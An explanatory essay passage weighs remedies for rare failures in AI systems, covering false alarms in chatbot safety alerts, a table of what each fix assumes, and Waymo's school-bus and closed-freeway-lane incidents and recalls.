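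False alarms also do more harm when they reach another person. A user whose harmless message goes to a slower model loses a few seconds, but a teenager whose parents get a mistaken alert may stop confiding in anyone, and some teenagers need help because of their parents. OpenAI acknowledges that catching more dangerous conversations means accepting more false alarms. It makes sense to switch models on weak evidence and alert people only on strong evidence, but the alerts will then miss more of the users who need them.

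### What each remedy assumes about the cause

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More rare examples | The system had too little relevant data and can generalise from more | Failures caused by poor sensors, a bad training goal or a conflict between rules |
| Simulated rare scenes | The designers can imagine the scenes and make them realistic | Combinations that nobody imagined |
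| Explicit rules | The right response is known, and the system recognises when the rule applies | Cases that the system misclassifies, and conflicts with other rules |
| Limits on where the system operates | The dangerous conditions are easy to define or detect | The same failure in places or at times outside the limit |
| Handing over to a person | The system knows when it needs help, and the person understands the situation in time | Confident mistakes by the system, and mistakes by the person |

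The school bus failures show why the cause matters when choosing among these fixes. Waymo's report describes cars that stopped for the bus and then gave priority to getting out of its way. A rule about which goal comes first fits that reported cause much better than more footage of school buses, which would not obviously have changed what the cars did. More footage would be a sensible remedy if the cause were that the system learns to drive entirely from examples. Koopman writes that he would expect such a system to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules. For instance, a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post.

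Simulation could have supplied thousands of encounters, which a four-hour session in a parking lot could not. It would have caught the January 12 failure only if someone had thought to simulate a remote assistant giving the wrong answer. In that case the car asked a person for help, which had seemed to be the safe option, and the person made the mistake. Extra training for the software would not have prevented it.

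Limits on operation are the only remedy in the table that works before anyone has found the cause. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had a better fix. Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and refused, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The limit would have removed about eight hours of service each school day and prevented nearly all the violations while Waymo worked on the software.

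Waymo did accept a limit for the closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo had no final fix when it recalled the cars after 11 such incidents, so it is keeping them off freeways for now. A clean record during this period is no evidence that the eventual fix works, because the cars have no chance to enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo will have to start counting incidents when the cars return to freeways.
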